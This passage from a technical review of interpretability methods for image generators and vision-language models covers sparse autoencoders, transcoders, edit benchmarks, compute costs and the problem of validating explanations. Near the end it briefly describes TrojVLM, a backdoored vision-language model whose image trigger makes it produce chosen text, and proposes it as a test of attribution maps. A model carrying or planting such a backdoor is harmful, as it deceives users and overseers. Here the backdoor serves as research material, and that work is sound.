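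To check the timing, Yeung and colleagues switched the prompt partway through generation, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four steps. They then used a simple classifier to identify the step from the difference between the SAE features with and without the switch. Because they chose the step, this is a rare test with a known right answer. The classifier was right 45% of the time with the new SAE and 31% with the raw one, compared with 25% for guessing.

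Earlier switches change the picture more, so a classifier could succeed just by measuring the size of the change. When the researchers removed this clue, the new SAE's accuracy rose to 54%, while the other SAE's fell to 27%, which is about chance.

Separate SAEs for each step did better still, at 63%, but their features can't be followed from one step to the next. The test also covers only timing. Yeung and colleagues say what the features mean and what causal role they play are still open questions.

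### Circuits in FLUX.1

*DifFRACT* traces how the words of a prompt lead to a colour or a shape. It uses transcoders and attribution graphs, as Yang and colleagues did for Gemma 3. The first 19 blocks of FLUX.1 schnell process the text and the image in two parallel streams that meet only in the attention layers. The researchers trained a transcoder with 49,152 features for each stream in each of the first 16 blocks, 32 in all.

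Each transcoder also receives the current step $t$, which rescales and shifts its input:

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x \odot (1 + \text{scale}(t)) + \text{shift}(t)$$

To test whether this helps, the researchers retrained some of the transcoders without it. Removing it made almost no difference in the image stream. In the text stream, the error roughly doubled at one layer, and at another the transcoder needed 3.5 to 5.3 times as many active features for a similar error. For a given number of active features, the transcoders were about as accurate as SAEs of the same design, or slightly better.

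The graphs can reveal features that a search by activation would miss. For the prompt "a baseball bat on a table", the graph contained features for "batter", "hand" and "glove", none of which is active on the word "bat". Suppressing these context features turned the bat into a plain stick in 87.5% of pictures, according to human annotators. Suppressing the features for the bat itself did so in 27.1%, and more often replaced or removed the object. An AI judge also rated the object a plain stick more often when the context features were suppressed, but in only 37.5% of pictures, because it still classified many of the sticks as bats.

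Colours gave the researchers a chance to compare the graph with simpler ways of choosing features. FLUX.1 often draws a white stop sign in red. In the graph for an image feature that responds to red areas, features on the words "stop sign" raise its activation and features for "white" lower it, and the first group wins. The researchers suppressed the red feature together with three others, which they chose in four different ways, and tested the results on eight prompts with 30 random seeds each:

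| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Plus the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Plus the three with the largest contrast to a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Plus the three most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
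| Plus three from the graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

The features from the graph do only slightly better than features that are often active together with red, and the difference in producing the requested colour is not statistically significant. The graph mainly helped to preserve the object, but this advantage shrank from 7.9 to 2.5 percentage points when an AI judge did the labelling. The advantage was larger in two other models, again according to an AI judge. In one clear failure, with the prompt "a blue strawberry on a white plate", the features from the graph destroyed the strawberry in all 30 pictures.

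The graphs are also incomplete. Earlier features in the simplified graph account for only 46% of the quantity to be explained for image features, compared with 84% for text features. For image features, error nodes account for another 30%. The graphs also leave out the 38 blocks that come after the two-stream part of the network. The examples came from an exploratory search through about 2,000 features and 150 graphs, so they show what the method can find but not how often it works.

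### Scoring an edit

Most work on diffusion features uses edits as evidence. The reasoning is that if a feature stands for "red dress", adding it should make a dress red and leave everything else alone. A good score therefore has to measure both the intended change and any unintended changes.

Surkov and colleagues built an early benchmark of this kind. They generate two pictures from the same noise with prompts that differ in one respect, such as a pig and a bunny, and move features from the first into the second. They measure the intended change as the CLIP similarity between the new picture and the pig prompt, and the overall change with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look. SAE features allowed finer control over the mix than individual neurons or a simple transfer of all the activations. The benchmark includes only pairs for which the model drew what the prompts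 asked for before any features were moved.

In this test, the researchers must generate the pig before they can choose its features. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a text description instead. For each SAE feature, it collects the 64 image patches that activate the feature most and averages their representations in SigLIP 2, a model that matches images with text. A request for a "red dress" then retrieves the feature whose average representation is closest to the request's. Subtracting the representation of "dress" from the request keeps the search from returning features for dresses of any colour.

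Researchers trained 150 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on two single-step image generators. Some SAEs reconstructed the generators' activations very well but left few features to search. One explained 99.97% of the variance while using only 1.5% of its features.

Their editing benchmark has 1,000 cases, covering colours, materials, textures and other details. It includes two simple baselines. One rewrites the prompt and generates the picture again from the same noise. The other takes the difference between the activations for the original and rewritten prompts and adds it to the region being edited. The table gives the gain in similarity to the request inside that region, followed by the change outside it, measured by LPIPS (both multiplied by 1,000). The figures for single features are averages over 15 dictionaries, using the improved search.

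| Image generator | Rewritten prompt | Activation difference | Single SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 37.9 / 393 | 38.8 / 147 | 30.6 / 160 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 36.4 / 290 | 29.0 / 60 | 19.9 / 52 |
| SANA (parent of SANA-Sprint) | 39.3 / 421 | 34.8 / 219 | 28.4 / 239 |

Single features did surprisingly well, given that each edit uses only one direction from a dictionary, but the activation difference produced a larger gain in all three generators and caused less damage in two. That method has the advantage of using the activations for the rewritten prompt. Rewriting the prompt caused by far the most damage, partly because it regenerates the whole picture.

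In this benchmark, SigLIP 2 helps choose the feature and the best strength for each edit, and it also scores the result. Any quirks in how it scores "red dress" could therefore inflate the scores of the features it helped select.

Xu and colleagues also found that better search made the intended changes larger but did not consistently reduce the damage. They suggest that the patches that activate a feature show what it responds to, while the damage depends on what its direction adds to the network, which may be different.

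He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, combine the two sides of the score into one number. They work with smaller diffusion models for faces, dogs and churches, and use classifiers to measure attributes such as smiling or blond hair before and after an edit:

$$\text{EPR} = \frac{\text{average change in the target attribute}}{\text{average change in the other attributes}}$$

For smiling, their method scored 4.47, the best of five image-editing methods scored 3.36, and passing the faces through the system without any edit scored 0.68. For "big nose", their method scored 1.06 and the best of the five scored 1.04, with standard deviations above 0.6 over 32 images, which amounts to a tie. Because the score is a ratio, a barely visible edit can score as well as a strong one if its side effects are equally faint. The formula also uses the absolute size of each change, so an edit that removed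 a smile would count as much as one that added it.

Removing a concept seems to be a simpler test, because the researcher only has to check whether the concept is gone. Lei and Yao used 142 prompts that tend to produce nudity. A detector flagged 59 pictures from the original SDXL, 16 with the best earlier method, and one when they suppressed the relevant SAE features. The detector counts bare feet, bellies and armpits as well as more intimate areas, and it doesn't measure changes to the rest of the picture. More generally, Lei and Yao report that traces of a removed concept can remain or a different concept can take its place.

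### Does a successful edit explain normal generation?

A method can edit images well without explaining how the model makes them. In the benchmark of Xu and colleagues, the activation difference produced the requested change better than single features did, but it is an unlabelled mixture of everything that differs between two pictures. Rewriting the prompt can also produce the change without explaining it. Even if an edit shows that a direction can produce a red dress, the model may normally produce one by other means.

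The problem is worse when researchers train the direction to make the edit. He et al. first train an ordinary SAE, then learn a second set of directions that turn its features into changes such as a smile. They steer with these learned directions instead of the SAE's own, so their edits depend partly on training for that purpose. The single feature most closely tied to smiling predicts whether a face is smiling with only 67% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

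El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, also decide in advance what each feature should mean. They edit the representation of the prompt in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and report that swapping hair colour worked in every image they inspected (more than 50), though other parts of the picture sometimes changed too. Because they make the edit before the first denoising step, it does little to explain how the picture forms.

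The strength of the interventions is another concern. In *DifFRACT*, an intervention multiplies a feature's activation by a chosen number, so multiplying by zero would switch the feature off. The experiments with blind labelling used multipliers between −100 and 100, but never zero. These features are never negative in normal use, so multiplying "cat" by −30 not only removes the cat signal but also pushes hard in the opposite direction, which never happens when the model generates a picture normally.

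The range of useful strengths can also be narrow. For prompts with a red object on the left, the researchers boosted the features for "right" and reversed those for "left". At strength 3, almost nothing moved. At strength 10, the red object appeared on the right in 85% of pictures. At strength 30, 59 of 80 pictures were unrecognisable.

Despite these objections, an intervention at least tests causal influence, while a gallery of the pictures that activate a feature most strongly does not. An intervention can also show that an appealing explanation is wrong. For the prompt "a room without a cat", FLUX.1 usually draws a cat. The researchers found text features for emptiness that were active on the word "without", which suggests that the text side of the model represents the negation. But amplifying those features produced a room without a cat in only 12.5% of pictures, compared with 8.75% without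 intervention, so the emptiness features have little influence on the picture. Suppressing the cat features removed the cat from all 80 pictures.

Controls can help rule out that any strong intervention would have the same effect. Suppressing a feature for reflections in water or mirrors often weakened or removed the reflection. Applying the same multiplier to two features from the same layer that had little influence in the graph changed none of 85 pictures. But the multiplier acts on a feature's own activation, so the intervention is weaker for a weakly active feature. Matching the size of the interventions would make the control more convincing.

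A gentler experiment in *DifFRACT* comes closer to normal generation. For 86 graphs, the researchers removed one feature's actual contribution at one position in the original model, without exaggerating the change. They then compared the resulting changes in other features with the influences in the graph. The rank correlation averaged 0.68 for graphs of image features and 0.55 for graphs of text features, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly. The graphs of FLUX.1 therefore capture some of the influences in the original model, but pairs of features with similar predicted influence could differ more than tenfold in their actual effect. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, ran their interventions on Gemma 3 only in the replacement model.

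## How much does it cost to explain a large model?

Yang and colleagues traced only a few pictures through Gemma 3 4B, partly because of the effort and computation involved. They say that each circuit takes so much human effort that the method is difficult to evaluate quantitatively, and that adapting circuit tracing from text models significantly increased the computation needed. Some steps, such as training the transcoders, are done once per model, while others must be repeated for every prompt.

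### Costs that arise once per model

Training a dictionary requires activations. If researchers save them to disk, the space they need is roughly

$$\text{bytes} = 2 \times T \times L \times d$$

for $T$ tokens, $L$ layers and $d$ numbers per vector, at two bytes per number. One picture in Gemma 3 4B takes 2 × 256 × 34 × 2,560 bytes, or about 45 MB. Yang and colleagues trained on 144,000 passages of 2,048 tokens and 216,000 pictures, which comes to about 350 million tokens without the captions and questions. Saving one vector per layer for each of them would take about 61 TB. Researchers can avoid this by computing activations during training and discarding them, but then they have to run the model again for every new dictionary.

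In a diffusion model, the number of vectors also grows with the number of denoising steps, and it doubles if the model uses guidance. Surkov and colleagues collected 384 million vectors per block from SDXL Turbo running for one step. The same number of images and positions over 50 steps, with both guidance runs, would give about 38 billion vectors per block.

The size of the dictionaries depends on the model's width $d$ and depth $L$. A set of transcoders with $F$ features per layer has about $2 \times F \times d \times L$ parameters, since each feature needs one vector for reading and one for writing. For Gemma 3 4B, with 163,840 features per layer, that is 28.5 billion parameters, about seven times as many as the model itself has. Yang and colleagues set $F$ to 64 times the width, so a model twice as wide would need four times as many parameters per layer. More visual tokens or denoising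 steps don't enlarge the dictionary, unless researchers train a separate one for each step.

Some of this capacity is barely used. Yang and colleagues tried dictionaries 32, 64 and 128 times the width and found that many features almost never became active, especially in the early layers.

### Costs that arise with every prompt

With 48 features active per token in each layer, a picture produces about 418,000 feature activations in Gemma 3 4B, while each word adds 1,632. Yang and colleagues keep at most the 7,500 most influential activations when they compute a graph, and each graph takes 20 minutes to compute on one H100, a data-centre GPU. A picture with 1,120 visual tokens, the maximum for Gemma 4, would produce more than four times as many activations and about 19 times as many possible links between them.

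Finding out what the features in the graph respond to takes 60 times as long as computing the graph. Yang and colleagues need 20 GPU-hours to compute the activations of about 1,000 features on their collection of 28,000 pictures and 10,000 passages. Adding a few dozen pictures related to the prompt adds almost no computing time. They also make heat maps for all 28,000 pictures in advance, which takes only two hours, but the files fill about 2 TB because each picture has 256 maps.

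The table adds up these costs for different numbers of prompts, assuming 1,000 new features per prompt. The last row assumes that an expert spends one minute on each feature, which is probably optimistic.

| | 1 prompt | 24 prompts | 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the transcoders (8 GPUs for 60 hours) | 480 | 480 | 480 |
| Heat maps | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Attribution graphs | 0.3 | 8 | 33 |
| Activations of the features in the graphs | 20 | 480 | 2,000 |
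| **Total GPU-hours** | **502** | **970** | **2,515** |
| Expert hours | 17 | 400 | 1,667 |

Analyzing about 24 prompts takes as much compute as the training. In practice the number would be higher, because prompts share features and researchers can reuse the activations they computed for earlier prompts. If half of the features in each new graph were already stored, it would be about 46 prompts.

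If a GPU rents for $3 an hour, the computing for each additional prompt costs about $61, much less than 17 hours of an expert's time. We could therefore afford the computing to measure how often an intervention such as the planet swap works over 100 pairs of objects. But each swap needs a circuit for each of the two objects, and at one minute per feature, experts would need about 3,300 hours for the 200 circuits, or nearly two working years.

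### Naming features automatically

Using a language model to describe the features saves labour. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a pipeline for text models in which Llama 3.1 70B reads 40 short passages that activate a feature and writes a description. They put the cost at $200 per million features. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) reports about the same cost for a small text model using GPT-4o-mini ($0.0002 per feature), and $0.003 per feature using GPT-4o. At these prices, describing all 5.6 million transcoder features of Gemma 3 4B would cost about $1,000 to $20,000, if the examples were short texts.

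Yang and colleagues nevertheless call automated naming too expensive. One reason could be that pictures make prompts longer than text does. Forty passages of 32 tokens take up 1,280 tokens, while 40 pictures of 256 tokens take up 10,240, not counting the heat maps.

Researchers also have to find the examples first, which is harder with larger dictionaries. Paulo and colleagues searched 10 million tokens of text for passages that activate the features of Gemma 2 9B. With 131,000 features per layer, 30% were active at most 200 times and 15% were never active. With 16,000 features, about 10% were active fewer than 200 times. At the rate Yang and colleagues report, computing activations for every feature of their transcoders would take about 111,000 GPU-hours. That is an upper limit, since a single run of the model can compute activations for many features at once.

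### Publishing dictionaries for everyone

Large laboratories can spread the one-off costs over many users by publishing their dictionaries. The largest open release so far covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. For the 4B model, it contains 20 dictionaries per layer, or 680 in total, and another 680 for the chat version. The dictionaries differ in size, sparsity and where in the layer they apply.

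However, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report in *Gemma Scope 2* that they trained the dictionaries on activations from text, so the dictionaries may work poorly on visual tokens. Yang and colleagues found that transcoders trained on text and images explained more variance than those trained on text alone, with the largest gap in the middle layers. But they tested each set on its own kind of data, so the comparison doesn't show how well the text-only transcoders handle images.

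Users of a free dictionary must still pay to analyze each prompt. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* warns that circuit analysis can become very expensive on the larger models and suggests using 16,000 features per layer instead of 262,000, which lowers the cost but makes the analysis less detailed.

### Explanations by trial and error

Perturbation methods, which repeatedly hide parts of the input, need no dictionary and also work on models whose activations are inaccessible. *LEMON* (Qin, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) divides a picture into regions and a question into words, hides random combinations of them, and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. The linear model is designed to use few regions and words, and it can drop the picture or the text altogether.

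They compared LEMON with two older methods, DIME and MM-SHAP, on questions about images. The figures are averages per explanation:

| Model explained | Method | Runs of the model | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | DIME | 180,857 | 61.3 |
| CLIP | MM-SHAP | 96,030 | 9.8 |
| CLIP | LEMON | 2,714 | 7.5 |
| LXMERT | DIME | 263,610 | 42.6 |
| LXMERT | MM-SHAP | 103,622 | 30.7 |
| LXMERT | LEMON | 5,126 | 20.6 |

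Qin and colleagues advertise a 35- to 67-fold reduction in runs, but this range applies only to CLIP. For LXMERT the reduction is 20- to 51-fold. The time savings are much smaller, with LEMON only 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast as MM-SHAP. A few seconds per explanation is still far less than the 20 GPU-hours needed for a circuit in Gemma 3, but the explanation shows only which parts of the input mattered.

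Neither CLIP nor LXMERT generates content. A generative vision-language model can score a fixed answer in one run, so the method should work on it with a similar number of runs. A diffusion model would have to make a new picture for each perturbation. With 50 steps and guidance, 2,714 pictures would take about 271,000 runs of the network, and researchers would still need a way to score each picture.

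### Cheaper transcoders

The simplest way to reduce computation is to compute activations only for the features in a given graph, as Yang and colleagues already do. A graph usually contains fewer than 2,000 of the 5.6 million features, whereas tools for text models usually compute activations for all features in advance. Yang and colleagues' approach works on a multimodal model, but it leaves researchers without a list of named features to search. For example, when no feature for "six" appeared in the graph of the six-fingered hand, they had no such list in which to look for one.

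Another approach is to make the graphs smaller. A cross-layer transcoder can represent a feature that spans several layers just once, which might remove many of the near-duplicates in the Gemma 3 graphs. It reads the feature at one layer and lets it contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$\hat{m}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'} z_\ell + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'}$$

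Here $z_\ell$ holds the features read at layer $\ell$, and each matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'}$ translates them into a contribution to layer $\ell'$. McDougall and colleagues confirmed that the resulting graphs need fewer features and links. But the number of matrices grows with the square of the depth. Gemma 3 4B would need 595 instead of 34, and with the number of features Yang and colleagues use, the dictionary would grow from 28.5 billion parameters to about 264 billion. McDougall and colleagues released cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, neither of which can process images.

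*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) is open-source software that makes this training more affordable. It divides the features among several GPUs, because the whole dictionary may not fit on one. When few features are active, it looks up only their rows in the decoder instead of multiplying by the whole matrix. It also stores each number in the saved activations in one byte and compresses the files, which cut the disk space for one training run from about 20 TB to 4 TB. Storing activations this way loses some accuracy, with a reconstruction error of 12.5%.

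Draye and colleagues used this software to train a cross-layer transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B on 300 million tokens in 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours. The transcoder has 65,536 features for each of 16 layers. They have tested the software only on text models, and they still describe cross-layer transcoders as expensive to train and analyse. For a multimodal model, the extra training would be worthwhile only if researchers wanted to trace many prompts, because its benefit is that it reduces the number of features to examine in each graph.

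### Using the neurons that are already there

Researchers could also skip the dictionary and trace circuits through the model's own neurons. Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 MLP neurons per layer, or about 348,000 in total, so researchers would have one-sixteenth as many units to name as with the transcoders.

Arora and colleagues showed that this can work in Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model. They tested subject-verb agreement, for example whether "The parents" should continue with "are" or "is". Earlier comparisons had used the outputs of the MLP block, where each number mixes contributions from many neurons. They used the neurons inside the block instead, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also estimated each neuron's influence with a faster method that needs one backward pass instead of ten. About 200 neurons were then enough to reproduce the model's preference for the correct verb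 almost perfectly. This is a narrow grammatical task, but they also found small groups of neurons for the intermediate step from a city to its state when the model names a state capital.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) cites a similar result by Ye and colleagues (2025), who found that neurons can match learned dictionaries on standard benchmarks when only their stronger activations count. The paper's own experiments suggest that some of the money spent training transcoders goes to duplicating neurons the model already has. In 13 open transcoders, many features had nearly the same reading and writing directions as a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3, such features accounted for 58% of all feature activations in the 1B model and 83% in the 27B model. The waste may therefore be greatest in the largest models, where transcoders cost most.

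They also replaced MLPs with versions that keep only the most active neurons. This worked badly without training. After they trained one linear correction per layer, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with transcoders. For Gemma 3 4B, each correction has 6.6 million parameters, while one of Yang and colleagues' transcoders has 839 million. The neurons were still much worse than transcoders at reconstructing the MLP's output, which suggests that some of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on the model's predictions.

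Using neurons instead of transcoder features saves money but loses detail. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases and found a matching transcoder feature for 75.6% of 1,500 phrases, but a matching neuron for almost none. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when strongly active, but harder when weakly active. Few transcoder features in the early layers resembled neurons, so a transcoder may be more useful there.

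These experiments used text, and fine distinctions may matter even more in pictures. Nikankin and colleagues showed that researchers can trace neurons in vision-language models, but their circuits identify only which neurons matter, not what each one represents. A natural next test would be to repeat the sea otter and planet experiments with neurons to see whether the same visual concepts appear.

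### Building the explanation into the model

The most radical way to avoid these costs is to train a model whose outputs come with an explanation. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* with Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter text model. It is a diffusion model, but it fills in hidden words instead of removing noise as image diffusion models do.

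Just before the final word-scoring step, the model splits its activation $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The vector $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of directions for known, named concepts, $\hat{u}$ is a sum of directions for unnamed concepts, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The final step is linear, so each word's score is exactly the sum of their three contributions. If a word scores 10, known concepts might supply 6, unnamed concepts 3 and the remainder 1. Researchers can get these numbers from a normal run of the model, without a separate dictionary or attribution graph.

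The extra parts make up 4% of the parameters. Madsen and colleagues found that the loss in performance stayed small and did not grow across a thousandfold range of training compute. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

Most of the additional work goes into the training data, because the model needs examples labeled with concepts. Madsen and colleagues had a language model tag 44 million short pieces of text, then condensed about 500 million tags into 33,732 concepts. A smaller model used these concepts to label 11 billion pieces of text (1.5 trillion tokens). They also built a searchable index for tracing outputs back to similar training texts. The index takes up 808 GB even after roughly 64-fold compression.

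This approach can't explain existing models, and only developers who can afford to train a large model can use it. The exact breakdown also covers only the last step. It shows that a concept raised the score of a word, but the layers that activated the concept are as difficult to interpret as those of any other transformer. A multimodal version would also need concept labels for pictures, including for properties such as position and texture that are hard to put into words.

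## How can an explanation be checked when nobody knows the true mechanism?

Anyone can download the weights of Gemma 3 4B and reproduce every number it computes for a picture. But nobody has an independent account of that computation in the terms explanations use, such as "features for Mars raise the score of the word 'Mars'", so researchers have nothing to compare a proposed circuit with.

Procedures for checking explanations are also hard to test. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that testing such a procedure means trying it on true and false circuits, and nobody knows which circuits are true for the models of interest.

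### Several explanations can fit the same network

There may be more than one correct explanation. For example, the logical function XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One circuit for XOR computes "x or y" and "x and y", and outputs 1 when only the "or" is true. Another computes "x and not y" and "y and not x", and outputs 1 when either is true.

| x | y | x or y | x and y | x and not y | y and not x | Output of both circuits |
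|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers can't tell from the outputs which circuit a network uses. The intermediate columns differ, so the network's internal activations could help, but these are continuous numbers that researchers have to interpret. If a neuron computes x + y, its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an "or" gate if researchers count everything above 0.5 as "on", and an "and" gate if they raise the threshold to 1.5.

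Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR and listed every explanation that met the usual standards. They found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where swapping activations had exactly the effect the algorithm predicted. They found 159 such places, including some for each algorithm.

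The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for explanations that started from subnetworks, and from 8 to 3,700 for those that started from algorithms. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem for large models. An explanation of XOR has to fit only four distinct inputs, while an explanation of a vision-language model has to fit countless pictures. But larger models also allow more alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 perfect circuits in just the last layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

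One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it helps people predict or control the model. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different basic entities but make the same predictions.

This is reasonable as long as the rival explanations lead to the same decisions, but often they won't. For example, a developer who wrongly blames the image encoder for Gemma 3's miscount of the six-fingered hand will retrain the wrong part. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either, since simplicity did not single out one explanation in the experiments of Méloux and colleagues.

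Without ground truth, researchers check explanations indirectly. They intervene on the model, ask people to label its features, build models with a mechanism they have chosen, or test whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour on new inputs.

### Interventions can create unnatural states

The main evidence for most circuits, including those that Yang and colleagues traced in Gemma 3, comes from interventions. Using interventions as evidence of how a model normally works assumes that the altered state resembles one the model could reach by itself.

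Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show why this assumption often fails in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations for one class fill a disc of radius $r$, with one activation at $(r, 0)$ and another at $(0, r)$. Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, about 41% further than the edge. This combination never occurs naturally, even though each coordinate does. In language models, they found similar shifts away from natural activations with three common techniques, including SAE reconstructions.

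A shift is harmless if the later layers ignore it, but misleading if it activates connections that the model never normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates this with a network of three hidden units, described here with simple numbers. For an input $x$, the first unit holds $x$ but has no connection to the output, the second always holds 0, and the third holds $x$. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals $x$.

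Suppose a researcher patches activations from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$. Replacing the first two units completely gives $(5, 0, 1)$, and the output stays at 1. But patching only the direction in which these two units rise together gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes 5. The researcher would conclude that this direction carries the input, even though the third unit alone determines the output in every normal run.

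*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports a similar result in a real text model that had to name the recipient in sentences like the one about Alice, Bob and the snack. Patching one direction in an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but patching the whole layer did not reduce it.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) made such hidden routes detectable by adding their own to four text models of up to seven billion parameters. The added units were inactive on every test prompt, so they did not change the models' behaviour. After an intervention, switching the units off showed whether the intervention's success had depended on them.

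When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", treating activations far from any natural one as a sign of a misleading intervention worked worse than guessing. Distance from the nearest natural activation had an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Liu and Chen did better by restricting later neurons to their natural ranges and measuring how much of the answer remained. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden route pushed individual neurons outside those ranges, but it was unreliable when only the combination of values was unnatural.

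Learned interventions are the most vulnerable, because training favours any direction that produces the desired answer. In distributed alignment search (DAS), researchers train a direction so that swapping activations along it changes the output as a hypothesised algorithm predicts. When Liu and Chen ran DAS on the pronoun task with planted routes that the test could detect, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on those routes.

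In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their natural ranges, compared with about 30% in Qwen2.5-7B for a restricted form of DAS on subject-verb agreement. Ordinary patching in text models may therefore be fairly safe, although the test misses unnatural combinations of values within those ranges. The results are less reassuring about the extreme multipliers in *DifFRACT*.

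The choice of interventions also affects the result. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) showed this for small image and text models, and found that some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support.

### What human labels can establish

People can judge whether a label suits a feature without knowing the mechanism. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) collected more than 15,000 responses about features of six image encoders to test how well people understood where a feature is active and what it represents. General-purpose encoders were consistently harder to interpret than encoders of the same size trained on labelled images. However, people can agree that a feature represents stripes even if it has no effect on the output.

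Synthetic images bring human concepts closer to ground truth because the data recorded with each image can determine the one correct rule. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) uses such a benchmark, with 16 concepts, three classes and six rules. Its score measures whether the explanation agrees with the correct rule, but a classifier can reach the right class in some other way. The paper's second benchmark, of bee photographs, is a weaker test because it assigns the same concepts to every picture in a class without checking that they are visible.

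### Building models with a known mechanism

Researchers can compare an explanation with the true mechanism only if they built that mechanism into the model themselves. A tool called Tracr can compile a short program into the weights of a transformer. The resulting network follows the program, but most of its weights are zero, so it is very different from a trained network.

Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new transformers to follow the same programs. They assigned each variable in a program to an attention head or MLP. During training, they ran the program and the transformer on one input, but replaced a variable's value and the output of its assigned head or MLP with those from another input. They penalized the transformer if its final output differed from the program's.

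On its own, this penalty leaves a loophole, because unassigned parts can still help to compute the answer. They close it with a second penalty:

$$\sum_{b,\,s} \mathrm{Loss}\bigl(y_b,\ \mathrm{IntInv}(M, b, s, V)\bigr)$$

Here $V$ is an unassigned part of the transformer $M$, and $y_b$ is the correct output for input $b$. $\mathrm{IntInv}$ is the transformer's output for $b$ when the activations of $V$ are replaced with those from input $s$. To avoid the penalty, the transformer has to give the correct output for $b$ whichever input $s$ is used.

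*InterpBench* contains 86 small transformers built in this way. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of them to compare five methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, which learns which parts to keep. An earlier comparison, based mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found no clear difference between the two.

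Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB* (short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), combine one planted circuit with four ordinary text models of up to eight billion parameters. For the ordinary models, they measure the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ much as Nikankin and colleagues did:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the preference for the correct answer, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. If the preference is 4 for the full model, 0 with everything replaced and 3 for the circuit, then $f$ is 0.75. The score is the area between 1 and the curve of $f$ across ten circuit sizes, so 0 is best.

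Another part of *MIB* starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm. If a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one, replacing the activations for the carry with those from 30 + 47, which has no carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32. In Llama 3.1 8B, such swaps gave the predicted answer 54% of the time with DAS, 47% with selected neurons and 38% with SAE features, averaged over layers. In Gemma 2 2B, all three scored between 31% and 33%. Without ground truth, we can't tell whether the methods failed on Gemma or Gemma doesn't carry the one.

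Higher scores can be ambiguous too. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which describes a competition built on *MIB*, reports that non-linear methods improved substantially on this part of the benchmark. But Grant and colleagues cite an argument that, under certain assumptions, a powerful enough non-linear mapping can align *any* algorithm with a network. A good score from such a method is therefore weaker evidence that the model uses the algorithm.

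No comparable benchmark seems to exist for models that read or generate pictures. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes what is probably the closest case, TrojVLM, a vision-language model with a planted backdoor. A small trigger in an image makes the model produce a chosen text. When the trigger was present, the model focused on both the areas relevant to the question and the trigger in the upper left corner.

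A backdoor like this could provide a basic test of attribution maps, since a map that misses the trigger must be wrong. But researchers know only the cause and effect of the planted behaviour, not the steps in between. Synthetic image pairs that differ in one attribute have the same limitation, and so does Yeung and colleagues' test, in which they switched the prompt at a chosen denoising step.

### Do results on planted mechanisms carry over?

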